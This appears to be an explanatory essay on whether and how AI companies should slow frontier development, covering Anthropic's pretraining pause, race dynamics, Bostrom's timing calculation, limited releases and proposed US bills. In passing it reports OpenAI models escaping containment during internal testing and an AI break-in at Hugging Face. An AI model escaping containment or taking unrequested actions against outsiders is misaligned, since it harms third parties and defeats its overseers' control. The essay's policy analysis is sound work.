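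The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day offer absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 85 km/h does little good if the driver doesn't know where the edge is. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can see the danger coming, but less so if tests can reveal a dangerous model before it does serious harm, which is roughly what Amodei believes.

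The six weeks can still be useful even if they barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. If engineers use the time to make the weights much harder to steal, they protect every later model. The estimate also weakens the complaint that Anthropic's delay will lead to deaths by postponing cures, because if research barely slows down, most of the benefits should arrive nearly on time.

### When one company waits and the others don't

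*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gaps this small limit what any company can achieve alone. Suppose US companies A and B would build a dangerous system in 12 and 14 months, and Chinese company C in 21.

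| Who waits | First dangerous system | Built by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | A |
| A waits 6 months | Month 14 | B |
| A and B wait 6 months | Month 18 | A |
| A and B wait 12 months | Month 21 | C |
| All three wait 12 months | Month 24 | A |

If A waits six months alone, the world gains only two months and B takes the lead, which could make things worse if B is less careful than A. If A and B both wait six months, the world gains the full six, because C is still further behind. If they both wait a year, the world gains only nine months and C takes the lead. The world gains the full year only if C waits too.

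In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

The table leaves out two arguments for a company waiting even if its competitors don't. First, a company that stops running a risky model prevents that model's accidents, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face without anyone else's agreement. Second, the table assumes that companies don't influence each other. Amodei hopes they do, and calls his strategy a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much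 more interested in it.

He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company in second place can also set a good example, and that Anthropic's example is still far from good enough to justify racing.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much waiting is enough. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states could then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The US lead over China might provide enough time if Amodei is right, but only an international agreement would if Lifland is right. The AI Futures Project wants the US to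 pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious about negotiating. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan aims to postpone superintelligence until 2040.

### A calculation in years of life

Waiting until 2040 to build superintelligence would mean that hundreds of millions of people die before it could help them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will eventually die without radical medical progress.

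In his simplest example, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone. Writing p for the probability that it goes badly, building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

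which is true for any p below about 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but governments and companies can also build it later. Suppose that a share m of people die during a one-year delay, and that safety research in that year reduces the risk from p to q. Leaving aside the value of the extra year itself, waiting is better if

(1 − m) × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so with a starting risk of 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile on average if it brings the risk below 19.4%. But the answer varies widely from person to person.

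| Chance of dying within the year | Level the risk must fall below, from 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (a young adult) | 19.9% |
| 0.75% (the world average) | 19.4% |
| 10% (someone in their late eighties) | 11.1% |

A delay that is clearly good for a 20-year-old can be bad for her great-grandmother. Old and seriously ill people would gain the most from a cure, and they bear most of the harm of waiting for one.

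Bostrom's more detailed models add factors such as quality of life and the pace of safety research. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because researchers can learn more about safety once they have the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

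The calculation is open to several objections. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. For anyone who also counts future generations, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a very long delay. The life expectancy of 1,400 years is also an assumption. If superintelligence only doubled people's remaining 40 years, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 50%. Less powerful AI may also find many of the cures, so fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Finally, people could not opt out of this risk the way a patient can refuse surgery.

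Bostrom's advice to pause late also assumes that developers can keep a finished system under control while they study it. OpenAI's models escaped containment during that kind of study. His argument therefore supports improving containment before training a more capable model, which is close to what Anthropic says it is doing. The 14-day wait comes after training and looks more like the pause he recommends, though it restricts only one use of the model.

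### Releasing part of a model, or to some people

Companies can also release a model in a limited form. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

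This gives most people most of the benefits early, while only applicants Anthropic has approved get the riskiest abilities. But an independent researcher or a small hospital's security team may have a good reason to use Mythos and no chance of approval. The safeguards on Fable will also block some harmless questions and miss some dangerous ones. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" it wanted.

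Restricting access does much less to address misalignment. Mythos can still do something nobody asked for when an approved customer gives it an ordinary task. Anthropic addressed this danger more directly by also limiting its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. Because Moonshot could not control who used it by approving customers, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

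A public model that knows less about attacks is modestly safer, but it is probably also less useful to people defending their systems, who can't apply for a version with the missing knowledge. A skilled attacker could still train the public model further on attack material. The victims of a successful attack would have had no say in the release and may not have benefited from it.

### Who should decide

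In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The two conditions are useful because they separate a technical question from a question of values. Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to stay under control, but their agreement wouldn't show that the public wants to live with it. But the statement doesn't define either condition precisely. A ban could last indefinitely if a few respected scientists kept dissenting, and much of the harm would fall on people dying of curable diseases. The ban could also end too early if governments accepted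 a panel of friendly experts as a consensus.

The delays of 2026 met neither condition and were not meant to. Company executives decided when to stop and when to start again. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. A slower race can benefit the leader, and outsiders can't easily check a company's stated reasons. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when OpenAI was considering a pause in September, it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage doesn't prove the safety concerns were a pretext, but outsiders need better evidence than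 a press statement to rule that out.

Other critics think Anthropic shouldn't be competing to build frontier AI at all. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

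Both companies have proposed rules for the whole industry. On 30 November, OpenAI suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer could show that its safeguards work.

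OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also expects it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks but not at predicting text.

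Amodei proposes a law that would let a government agency block the training or use of a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, because it rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland prefers limits on computing power because officials can measure it. Judgements about whether a model is safe enough would be controversial, because the science of risk assessment is still immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies present a structured argument that a training run is safe, as in aviation, but acknowledges that these arguments can't yet be as rigorous. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

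Congress is considering several bills, but none has become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban instead.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop |
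|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreed limits | Not settled | Models that would pass the next limit without adequate safeguards |
| Amodei's proposed law | A government agency | Releases, and frontier training and use inside companies |
| FRONTIER Act | The new regulator | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | The release of any advanced model it has not approved |
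| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | The new regulator | Dangerous models, and capabilities that grow too fast |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | Superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits |

Requiring approval before release would work best against misuse by the public, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a company's internal tests. The SAFE AI Act would do more about such incidents, because it would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The ban would go furthest, but *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that it would also outlaw systems people already use. If so, the public would lose existing benefits as well as future ones.

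The bills may also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would not apply until July 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows its development. That forecast may be wrong, since in November Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. But a law that takes effect in 2028 would not delay the pretraining run that Anthropic plans to start in January.
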